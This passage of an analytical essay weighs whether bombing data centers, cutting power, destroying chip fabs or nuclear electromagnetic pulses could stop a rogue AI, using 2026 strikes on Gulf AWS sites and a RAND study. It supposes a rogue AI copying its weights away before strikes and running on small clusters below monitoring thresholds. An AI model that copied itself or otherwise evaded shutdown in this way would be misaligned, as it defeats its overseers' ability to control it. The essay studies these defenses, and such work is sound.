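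The estimate proved optimistic. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones but gave no date for reopening them, and it said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

### Why the strikes worked, and for whom

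Iran could find its targets without secret intelligence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), calls data centers big, sprawling industrial buildings that anyone can see on Google Maps. They also depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Kahn cites Winter-Levy's remark that destroying some of the cooling units can take a site fully offline, even if the computers are undamaged. Fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground and don't protect against drones.

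Winter-Levy predicted in March that such attacks would become more common and would spread beyond the Middle East. In October Ukrainian drones took out three Yandex data centers in Russia. So a government can almost certainly find a large data center and stop the work inside it, at least if the site is within range and has no serious air defense.

But Iran was not trying to eliminate a particular AI model. Its Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role that such data centers play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS runs some work for the American military, which Kahn reports includes using Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence functions. The public doesn't know whether the strikes interrupted that work. Even if they did, they could not have shut down Claude, because Anthropic runs it in several data centers. An interruption was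 useful to Iran, but a government facing a rogue AI would need to stop the model everywhere it was running.

AWS also told its customers to move their work to other regions. Most did so, using backups or whatever data they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Companies with a copy elsewhere faced only a short disruption, while those whose only copy was in Bahrain lost their data. Likewise, bombing a data center would destroy an AI's weights for good only if there were no copy elsewhere.

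Iran's attacks were also spread over time. They first damaged Amazon's Bahrain region on 1 March but did not take it completely offline until April. The delay hardly mattered in a war meant to inflict losses, but it gave Amazon's customers weeks to move elsewhere. Strikes on a rogue AI would have to land close together, or the system could respond to the first by copying itself elsewhere before the next.

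Amazon spent months trying to bring its sites back, whereas the company that trained a rogue AI would probably want it gone. The company's staff could point out the backups, delete them and refuse to restart anything. Their help may matter as much as the bombs in determining whether a strike succeeds.

### How concentrated the chips are

The largest AI data centers are few and enormous. The Emirati company G42 is building one in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, that will draw one gigawatt of power and cost about $30 billion. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, counting cooling and the rest of the server, a gigawatt is enough for about half a million advanced chips. The site is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers, and its first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it, although Tom's Hardware reported in September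 (*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*) that OpenAI had still not signed a lease on the campus.

Few companies can pay for buildings on this scale. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Few countries have many of these buildings. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the concentration of value in a single facility as a new kind of risk, because losing one could quickly put its owner at a strategic disadvantage. A government could probably stop anyone from training a new leading model by destroying a fairly short list of sites.

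But those estimates cover only the largest clusters. AWS has at least 117 zones, with three or more in each of its 39 regions, and Microsoft, Google, Oracle and several Chinese companies run their own networks. The Middle East had one cloud data center in 2018, and according to Christian, companies had opened 18 new cloud regions there by March 2026. Some of these sites would be adequate for running a leading model, though many would be useless for training one.

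### Why running a model takes less than training it

To train a model, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts all its weights after each batch. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a single chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Two thousand of them could finish in about two months. A model that needed a hundred times as many operations would need 200,000 chips to finish in the same time.

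The chips also have to exchange results constantly. Each one works on part of the batch or part of the model, and none can get far ahead until the others have sent their results. If the connections are slow, expensive chips spend much of their time waiting. Developers therefore put them in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links between them, which is why training sites are so large and easy to spot.

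Running the finished model doesn't change its weights. The chips pass the text through the model once for each word or piece of a word they produce, and they mainly need enough memory to hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 13 chips could just hold the model, though in practice an operator would use 16. Those fit into two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. The Abu Dhabi site is designed for 50,000 times as much power.

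Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the treaty drafted by the MIRI researchers would exempt from monitoring. A copy of a trillion-weight model could therefore run on a cluster that size without being monitored. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them would be needed.

Companies also have commercial reasons to run their models in many places. According to Brookings, training can happen almost anywhere, but users get answers sooner when models run close to them. Brookings also cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that running models will use more energy than training them from 2027 onwards. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend less clear, since companies might also spend more on training larger models. If McKinsey is right, a growing share of the world's AI chips will be in places chosen to be near customers, and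 an attacker would have to consider more sites.

Destroying the large sites could still greatly weaken a rogue AI. Half a million chips could run at least 30,000 copies of the trillion-weight model, at 16 chips each, and could be used to train a successor. Two surviving servers would run one copy, which could answer several requests at once, but they could not train a comparable model. Bombing might make the AI manageable for a while if the danger came from tens of thousands of copies working together, but not if it came from what a single copy could do. Nobody knows which would be true of a real rogue AI, and the case for bombing depends heavily on this.

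### Why RAND left bombing out

Vermeer left strikes on computing infrastructure out of his RAND study because he judged they would be hard to scale globally. The Gulf war is a rough test of that judgment.

The location of the data centers is probably a bigger obstacle than their number. A large air force could hit several hundred undefended buildings within days, and one bomb can do far more damage than a small drone. But the buildings are in dozens of countries, some with nuclear weapons, and bombing one without the host country's consent would be an attack on that country. Any list of targets would also be incomplete, because it would have to include pairs of servers in ordinary offices as well as campuses the size of a town.

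Bombing data centers would do enormous harm to everyone else. Damage to a few sites disrupted three of the UAE's largest banks. Bombing hundreds would cut off banks, hospitals and government offices around the world. It might also cut off some of the attackers' own military systems, since the Pentagon runs part of its work on commercial clouds. A government might accept this harm to prevent human extinction, but much less readily if a few copies of the AI were likely to survive anyway.

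Vermeer's conclusion seems right for a system that has spread widely, but his study was not about one running at five or ten large sites. Bombing has the best chance in that case, since the attackers could draw up a complete list of targets, and the damage would be serious but limited.

### Defending data centers

Since the attacks, data center owners have been looking for ways to protect their sites, and anything that protects a site from Iran might also protect an AI running inside it. According to EnterpriseAM, security analysts propose jammers, which disrupt a drone's flight path, and nets to catch the drones that get through. More expensive options are building underground and interceptor missiles like those of Israel's Iron Dome. G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, have announced that they will strengthen their sites but have not explained how.

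Analysts doubt that defenses will be enough to protect data centers. Brookings warns that hardening and air defenses may not reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply outside the fence. Winter-Levy points out that spending on protection also makes a data center less profitable, and that the economics of building in the Gulf already look more uncertain than they did. An underground site is still vulnerable because removing a gigawatt of heat takes a great deal of cooling equipment at the surface.

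None of these defenses would do much against a large air force determined to destroy the site. Jammers and nets are meant for small drones. Interceptors could shoot down some missiles, but an attacker with enough missiles could keep firing. The owner might also switch the defenses off if it wanted the strike to succeed.

Spreading data centers out is a more serious obstacle. Reuters reports, according to EnterpriseAM, that the UAE is considering replacing part of its planned five-gigawatt campus with a network of data centers around the country, so that a drone or missile attack would disrupt less at once. The plan is not final and would leave the first gigawatt where it is. It would turn one large target into many smaller ones, each of which could probably still run a model.

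Companies are becoming more secretive as well. Oracle has opened new data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is reluctant to reveal all their locations in case "bad actors" find out, an executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). He also described customers' interest in a "digital embassy", which would let a country move its cloud abroad in an emergency and keep control of it. This is a sensible defense against Iranian drones, but it would also mean that the operator had already prepared a service for moving systems out of the path of a strike.

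Distance from potential enemies also protects a data center. The Gulf sites are a short flight from Iran, while a data center in the middle of the United States is an ocean away from Iran, Russia or China. Training does not have to happen near users, so developers can choose remote sites for it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend remote sites to spare lives. Remoteness would make a foreign attack harder, but it would help the country's own government to act. Troops could surround the site and cut its cables with little risk to anyone else, though some of these sites have their own power plants and would not depend on the grid.

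### When bombing could be enough

Bombing has the best chance of stopping a system that exists only at a few known sites. A model is most likely to be in that position during training or soon afterwards, before its developer installs it in data centers around the world for customers to use. At that stage the weights are on the training cluster and in any backups, and a handful of employees may know where all the copies are.

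Such a system could already be causing trouble elsewhere, because an AI agent can run programs on another company's servers while the model directing it stays on its developer's chips. OpenAI's agents ran code at Hugging Face, but running code on a server does not put a copy of the model there. If the weights have not moved, destroying the developer's site would end the AI's part in everything it was doing, although ordinary programs it left behind might keep running. Bombing the servers it had broken into would achieve much less.

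The attackers would need good evidence that no copy had left, and they would have to strike the cluster and the backups at nearly the same time. A disk in a collapsed building may still be readable, so soldiers or inspectors would then need to secure the ruins and find the disks before anyone else did. AWS announced that it could not restore access to the data in its damaged zones, but that does not prove that every disk was destroyed.

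If soldiers can reach the site, seizing it would be better than bombing it, because they could check which disks they had captured. But even if soldiers could enter unopposed, a government might still bomb the site if it expected the weights to leave the building before they arrived.

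## Would destroying power plants or chip factories stop it?

An attacker who cannot list every data center might instead strike the power plants and chip factories they all depend on. Chips stop without electricity, and new ones come from a small number of factories. But a data center can run for days after the grid fails, and the chips already in use would last for years after the last factory closed.

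### How data centers get their power

A large data center usually draws power from the high-voltage grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It also has batteries downstream of the substation. According to Gerber (2026), operators keep them outdoors, in rooms inside the building or in the racks with the servers.

The batteries mainly have to bridge the gap until diesel generators take over, typically 10 to 20 seconds. According to Introl's *UPS and Battery Systems*, the biggest internet companies install enough for one or two minutes, cloud companies for about five, and financial firms often for 10 to 15. Some older sites have half an hour, according to Agee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, because industry standards leave the duration to the designer and the owner. Even a few minutes of battery power could matter, because a terabyte of weights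 takes 80 seconds to copy at 100 gigabits per second. Anyone cutting the power to a rogue AI would therefore want to cut the network cables first.

Diesel generators can run much longer, for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, and beyond that if trucks keep delivering more. Permitted and proposed diesel generators for data centers in Oregon alone total six gigawatts, twice the average power use of the state's homes.

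Some new data centers will not need the grid even in normal times. Connecting to it can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, so developers are building their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, found 46 sites with such plans and a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. That is about 30 percent of all planned capacity, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*.

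Few of these plants exist yet. In March 2026, data centers worldwide had two gigawatts of on-site gas power operating and about 114 gigawatts planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By comparison, S&P Global cites a projection that utilities will supply 82.9 gigawatts to US data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, in 2026.

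It is uncertain how much of their planned on-site power data center developers will build. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, expects on-site power to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of the growth. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for generating equipment. Either way, cutting off grid power will become a less reliable way to stop the largest new sites.

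### Disconnecting a site

A utility can disconnect a data center by opening switches at the substation, without damaging anything or cutting power to the neighbors. But the site's backup generators start within seconds and may keep it running for another four days, so someone also has to shut them down, and isolate the batteries if even a few minutes matter. Willing staff who can still reach the equipment could do this almost at once. If they refuse, police or soldiers could do it, or they could surround the site, turn back the fuel trucks and wait for the fuel to run out.

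A data center with its own gas plant may have no grid connection for a utility to cut. Latitude Media's *Behind the meter generation is picking up traction* describes a planned data center in Utah with 1.3 gigawatts of its own generation and no connection to the local grid. But gas turbines need a steady supply of fuel, usually from a pipeline whose operator can shut it off. Any diesel generators on the site would keep running until their fuel ran out. If bombing became necessary, destroying the turbines would not cut power to homes or hospitals, because the turbines supply only the site.

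Bombing a power plant on the public grid is a much cruder way to stop a data center. The grid pools the output of many plants, so losing one does not cut off any particular customer. The other plants produce more, or the grid operator cuts off some customers until demand matches supply. An operator willing to cut off the data center first could do so without anyone bombing a plant.

Destroying the substation that feeds the site would be more precise, although some substations supply a whole district rather than a single campus. Like opening the switches, it would leave the site with four days of diesel, but the damage would take far longer to reverse. This might make sense if the utility were in a hostile country or had lost control of its own switches.

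### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Russia began nationwide attacks on Ukraine's power plants in October 2022, and the campaign is the best current evidence of how much damage a national grid can withstand. Before the invasion, Ukraine could generate about 38 gigawatts on demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). In the first year it lost 19 gigawatts to occupation, destruction and damage, and attacks in the spring of 2024 reduced its capacity to 12 gigawatts.

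Ukraine then repaired plants and added new ones, and its energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts for the winter of 2025–26. Russia attacked again, and by mid-January 2026 the system could supply only about 11 of the 18 gigawatts needed, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*. In November, Fakti.bg's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine ahead of winter* (2026) put the expected capacity at 19.6 gigawatts, about half the pre-war level.

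Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 Russian attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025 alone, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Yet *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko et al., 2026) found that Ukraine had avoided a collapse of its energy system.

Fast repairs are one reason Ukraine still has some electricity despite Russia's attacks. In November 2026 the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly eight million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026). Ukraine can also import electricity from its European neighbors, and it has installed many small generators and solar panels. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7 percent of its small, scattered capacity, which is harder to find and easier to replace.

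A repaired power plant can be attacked again. Russia destroyed Ukraine's Trypilska plant in the spring of 2024, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025, soon after engineers had rebuilt it. Repairs are also getting harder. Spare parts for Kyiv's Soviet-era plants are running low, and the World Bank estimates the long-term cost of restoring the energy sector at about $91 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (2026). Interviewees in a Ukrainian study put the staff shortage at critical facilities at 25 to 30 percent, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

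A stronger attacker could probably do more damage than Russia has done to Ukraine's power grid. Ukraine shoots down many of Russia's drones, and Russia has largely refrained from striking the three nuclear plants still under Ukrainian control, which supply more than half of the country's electricity. A large air force that faced no defenses and was willing to hit every kind of plant could black out a country much faster, though data centers would still have diesel for their backup generators.

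### Who loses power first

Destroying power plants would harm the people around a data center long before it affected the AI. Ukrainian households went without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. During the following winter, some had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, according to the UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026).

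Most Ukrainian city households get their heating and hot water from central plants, and Russia also struck this heating infrastructure at least 74 times in six months, according to UN News (2026). Hundreds of thousands of people lost heating, many for weeks, as temperatures fell below -20°C. OHCHR found that outages cut off water in multistory buildings, disrupted healthcare and closed schools, and that some people left their homes.

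A data center with four days of fuel might well keep running after many of the hospitals around it had lost power. Hospitals need both steady power and a great deal of heat. The IEA describes one in the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr that can run its intensive care unit and surgical department for several hours on solar panels and a 30-kilowatt-hour battery, but few others are so well prepared. Fewer than half of Ukraine's medical facilities have panels and batteries, and none can run on its own for even a few hours, according to a Foreign Policy article summarized in Focus.ua's *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (2026). Some hospitals also have diesel generators.

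Small copies of an AI might be even harder to cut off from power. The two servers that could hold a trillion-weight model draw about 20 kilowatts, so the battery in Zhytomyr could run them for an hour and a half. A diesel generator small enough to tow behind a car could run them for as long as someone kept refilling it. Bombing a grid would shut down the largest sites once their fuel ran out, unless they had their own power plants, but it would leave copies like these running.

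Crews restoring power to homes and hospitals after a blackout would also restore it to the data centers, unless the authorities disconnected each data center separately. If they could do that, they would not have needed to bomb the grid. Destroying a grid therefore makes sense only where the attacker doesn't control the utilities, most likely in a foreign country whose government refuses to help. That government would see thousands of its people freezing and would probably respond as if it were at war.

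### Destroying the fabs

Bombing chip factories would prevent anyone, human or AI, from replacing failed chips or adding more, but it would not stop chips that are already running.

Chip factories are a far more concentrated target than power plants. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors in 2022 and South Korea had the other 31 percent. They forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47 percent by 2032 and that the United States would have 28 percent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's AI processors and most of its rivals' AI processors. All the leading factories print their finest circuit patterns with lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

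The same two organizations estimated in 2021 that if the world permanently lost Taiwan's contract chip factories, replacing their capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate assumes that ASML and the other equipment makers are still in business. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic. The company announced its first advanced fab there in May 2020 and began volume production only in late 2024, in peacetime and with government subsidies.

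A partial attack would accomplish much less. If only Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, South Korean and American fabs would still make advanced chips, and Chinese fabs, which lack ASML's best machines, would still make somewhat older ones. To stop production, the attacker would have to hit plants in several countries, some of them its allies or nuclear powers. This would also do great harm to everyone else, because cars, phones and medical equipment depend on the same factories. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year halt in Taiwan alone would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue.

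### How long the existing chips would last

Suppose 10 percent of the remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After one year 90 percent are left, after two years 81 percent, and after *t* years a fraction 0.9ᵗ. This fraction reaches one half when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years.

The 10 percent rate is only an illustration, but data from Meta suggests that it is not absurd. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a model on 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' memory another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had ruined a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9 percent a year, leaving half the chips after a little over seven years. But restarting or repairing the hardware often clears such a fault, so the share of chips lost for good was probably lower. At 5 percent a year,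 half would still work after 13 years. Failures might become more common as the chips age, and operators would also run short of other parts, though they could salvage some from broken servers.

Half of today's chips would be plenty for a rogue AI. Half of the half million chips at a one-gigawatt site could run about 15,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. If 10 percent of the full site's remaining chips failed each year, it would take 98 years to get down to 16 chips, enough to run one copy. The chips would almost certainly wear out sooner, but not soon enough to help in an emergency.

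Better software could also more than make up for the lost hardware. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for 6.6 years, the same training would take about 1,400 times less computation, and half of today's chips could do 700 times as much of it as all of them can now. The trend might well slow down, since researchers find many of these improvements by running experiments on more and more chips. But a shortage of chips would not keep an AI at its present level unless software also stopped improving.

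In an emergency like the one in RAND's exercise, where a cyberattack is already under way, only disconnecting data centers from power could work in time, and only where people could reach both the switches and the generators. Bombing the grid would take at least four days to shut down a data center with plenty of generator fuel, and Russia has not managed to bring down Ukraine's grid in four years. Destroying chip factories could matter only in a struggle lasting years, after people had shut down most of the AI's chips and needed to keep it from getting more. By then, people might also need new chips themselves to run hospitals, power grids and weapons.

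## What would nuclear weapons add?

The main argument for considering nuclear weapons against a rogue AI is that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could reach data centers that nobody has found. But the pulse would probably harm the public power grid more than the computers inside a large data center, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions.

### How the pulse forms

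A nuclear explosion gives off gamma rays, which are like X-rays but carry more energy. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains how an explosion above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse. The gamma rays travel down until the air is dense enough for them to hit molecules and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction, so together they act as an electric current. Like the current in a radio antenna, it sends out a wave, which reaches the ground. People there would receive no radiation from the weapon.

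The wave reaches every place within sight of the explosion, but its strength varies widely. The standard figure for the worst-hit place is 50,000 volts per meter. In an example that Savage and colleagues calculated, the average over the whole area was about a tenth of the peak.

Metal wires in the wave's path pick up a voltage. For a short wire, the voltage is roughly the field strength times the wire's length. At 50,000 volts per meter, a wire one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small electronic components. Longer wires generally pick up more, so equipment at the end of a long cable is at greatest risk.

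This fast pulse lasts about a millionth of a second. A much weaker one follows, similar to the effect of a nearby lightning strike. A slow pulse then lasts from a second to several minutes and acts on the grid much as a severe solar storm does. Its field is only tens of volts per kilometer, far too weak to harm a computer directly, but the voltage adds up along a long power line. At 35 volts per kilometer, a 100-kilometer line picks up 3,500 volts, which drives an almost steady current through the transformers at its ends. Grid transformers are built for alternating current, so a steady current can overheat them and disturb the voltage of the whole network until part of it collapses.

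### The evidence from 1962

The direct evidence comes from a few American and Soviet tests in the early 1960s. On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States conducted the Starfish Prime nuclear test high above the Pacific, about 1,400 kilometers from Honolulu. About 30 strings of streetlights went out on Oahu, roughly 1 percent of the island's streetlights.

Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, investigated whether the pulse had put out streetlights in Hawaii. Two facts count against the suggestion that the lamps' light sensors had reacted to the flash in the sky. The sensors had built-in delays so that headlights or lightning would not trigger them, and an engineer watching from a hillside saw no streetlights go out. Severe storms typically knocked out about four strings of streetlights, so 30 failing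 at once was far more than usual.

Vittitoe then calculated the pulse's effect on one of the failed circuits, a loop of wire about 900 meters long. He estimated a peak field of 5,600 volts per meter at Honolulu and found that the voltage in the loop would have been right at the level where its fuse broke down. At that level some strings would fail and others would survive, which is what happened. The bulbs were undamaged, and repairing a string took about five minutes.

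The failure of a few streetlights during Starfish Prime is weak evidence of a threat to civilization, but the test was not a severe one. The field at Honolulu was about a ninth of the worst-case figure, and Hawaii's electrical equipment in 1962 consisted largely of vacuum tubes and bulky mechanical relays, which are hardier than modern electronics. The Soviet tests took place over a vast desert region and did more damage, affecting long communications lines, power-line insulators, radar systems and diesel generators. The generators matter here because large data centers depend on them when the grid fails. But modern generators have quite different controls and protection, so they may not fail in the same way.

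Starfish Prime also damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society, because the Earth's magnetic field trapped fast electrons from the explosion. Today, people would want satellite links most when ground networks had failed.

### What a pulse would do to a modern grid

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities help to fund, studied the threat for three years and published its findings in April 2019. It tested protective relays, the small computers in substations that disconnect a line when something goes wrong. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately strong fast pulse could disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the relays at the ends of transmission lines across one of the country's large grids, and a more severe pulse could affect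 about 15 percent. The slow pulse could black out several states but was unlikely to immediately damage large numbers of transformers. EPRI rejected the belief that a pulse could cause a nationwide blackout lasting for years.

The EMP Commission, which Congress established in 2001, was much more alarmed. In its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008), on the country's critical infrastructure, it warned that losing much of the power system for a long time would probably be catastrophic, and that many people in cities and suburbs might die for lack of basic necessities (reproduced in Modern Survival Blog's *EMP Commission Warns Catastrophic Consequences*). Pry (2015) claimed in *The EMP Threat*, testimony to the House of Representatives, that a pulse could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

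The Commission and EPRI disagree more about whether a pulse would cause a long national blackout than about what the blackout would do. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions, which OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) sets out in detail. The article is a critique of EPRI by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry experts who side with the Commission.

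The Commission used data from the Soviet tests to estimate that the slow pulse could reach 85 volts per kilometer over the United States. EPRI used a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory and estimated a peak of 35. The Commission also found that relays malfunctioned or failed at surges of 3,000 to 5,000 volts, whereas those EPRI tested withstood surges until they reached 15,000 to 80,000 volts. EPRI did not disclose which relay models it had tested, so outsiders cannot tell how well they represent the relays in use.

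EPRI also covered a narrower problem. It modeled the slow pulse from a single explosion, repeating the calculation for 11 locations, and the Task Force complains that these scenarios would not produce the strongest possible fields. The 2019 study covered only the high-voltage transmission network, leaving out power plants and the local lines that deliver electricity to customers. In later preliminary work, EPRI found that the fast pulse might cause wide-scale damage to electronics and insulation on those local lines.

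The Task Force also thinks EPRI underestimated how far a failure could spread. In 2003, a blackout that began with overgrown trees touching power lines cut off an estimated 50 million people and more than 70 gigawatts of demand. EPRI estimated that a nuclear pulse over the same grid would cut off about 40 percent as much. The Task Force considers this wildly optimistic because the pulse would make relays malfunction at thousands of points at once.

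EPRI's financial ties to the utilities are a reason for some caution, but it worked with the national weapons laboratories, and its relay tests are useful evidence. They may well be a better guide to the effects of a single explosion than Pry's figure of nine in ten. But according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI acknowledged that its findings on the fast pulse were not conclusive, and it expected a normal recovery only if utilities had installed protection against that pulse.

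EPRI's 5 percent comes from a scenario in which most relays experience a fairly weak field. An attack on a rogue AI would be different, because covering a large country with a strong field would take dozens of explosions. If nearly all relays experienced a strong field, the damage would presumably be much worse, and the Commission's warning would be more accurate.

### What Vermeer's plan would require

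Vermeer told Vox that when people discuss hostile AI, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His RAND paper examines measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach, including HEMP and an internet shutdown. The fast pulse of a HEMP attack would be meant to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. Vermeer treats the slow pulse's damage to the grid mainly as harm to everyone else, but suggests that future work could consider it as a way to cut off the AI's power.

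He concludes that HEMP would be viable only under four assumptions: other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons, the pulse would damage enough of the AI's equipment, enough weapons would be available, and the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity.

The assumption about damage is doubtful because the most important targets are indoors. A building that reduces a field from *E₁* outside to *E₂* inside provides 20 log₁₀(*E₁*/*E₂*) decibels of shielding. Vermeer cites federal guidelines that give a building with metal siding and no windows 20 decibels, so a field of 50,000 volts per meter outside becomes 5,000 inside. The one-centimeter wire that would pick up 500 volts in the open picks up 50. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount.

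Five thousand volts per meter is a little less than Vittitoe's estimate of the field at Honolulu. That field acted on outdoor wires hundreds of meters long and put out one streetlight in a hundred. Chips are much more delicate than streetlights, but most of the cables inside a data center are far shorter than those wires. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) reports that, of several substation control house designs EPRI measured, a building with metal on all six sides performed best and protected the relays adequately.

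Walls do not stop a surge that comes in along a cable. The power supply is the most likely route, and a surge might damage cooling equipment or generator controls even if the chips survived. Fiber-optic network cables carry light rather than electric current, so they would bring in much less of the surge. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help some more than others. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a HEMP attack would do without carrying one out.

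A large data center is therefore likely to be better protected from the pulse than the houses, shops and clinics around it. The pulse might do more damage to a pair of servers in an ordinary office with big windows, but other electronics in the office and in neighboring buildings would be just as exposed.

### How many explosions?

Vermeer estimates that a single explosion could produce a pulse over more than a million square kilometers, but that only about 100,000 of them would experience a strong field, meaning more than three-quarters of the peak. He read the area off a diagram by Savage and colleagues, so the figure is approximate. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. To cover a tenth of it, an attacker would need

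15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so the same division gives 80, within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100. Covering all the land on Earth would take 1,500. The real numbers might be higher, because the areas of strong field would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They would be lower if a weaker field were enough.

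Vermeer calls the 10 percent notional, and it would not cover even the contiguous United States and China. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so the two together make up almost 12 percent of the world's land. Covering both would take about 176 explosions and would still miss data centers in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and elsewhere. A rogue AI would need only 16 suitable chips in one of those places to keep a copy of a trillion-weight model running.

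The explosions could not all happen at once, either. Each one ionizes the upper atmosphere, and Vermeer notes that an unknown interval would have to pass before the next could produce a full pulse. An AI system with copies in several regions might have time to react.

Destroying a short list of data centers would take far fewer weapons, and Vermeer assumes that the United States has enough or could get them. But a government that had such a list would also have less destructive ways to stop the AI.

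Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four of his assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. He calls HEMP highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. That seems right, and given his figures, it is hard to see what those circumstances would be.

### Nuclear strikes on the sites themselves

A nuclear weapon could also hit a data center directly. It would destroy a much larger area than a conventional bomb, which might matter for a 26-square-kilometer campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, or for an underground one. But conventional weapons can disable even an underground site by hitting its cooling equipment, and the attacker could strike again if the owners repaired it.

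A direct nuclear hit would do more than a conventional bomb to destroy disks holding the AI's weights, but it might also make any surviving disks harder to find. An explosion near the ground draws up soil and debris, which become radioactive and come down as fallout. Inspectors would have trouble searching the contaminated ruins.

The fallout would harm people far from the site. Fallout from the American Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 sickened people on Rongelap, an atoll more than 100 kilometers away. The area affected depends on the wind and on the size and height of the explosion. If the fireball doesn't touch the ground, there is much less local fallout, but the blast, heat and radiation would still kill people over a wide area.

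A nuclear strike on a remote data center would expose fewer people to its effects, but many data centers are close to large cities. Vermeer notes that many data centers and internet connections are concentrated in Loudoun County, Virginia, which is in the suburbs of Washington, D.C. Using a nuclear weapon there would devastate part of the capital region.

If enough cities burned, far more people could die of hunger than in the explosions. Fires can carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and it blocks sunlight for years. *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed study, combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the results. In its smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb against each other's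 cities and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Roughly 250 million people worldwide would have no food by the end of the second year. In a war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion could die.

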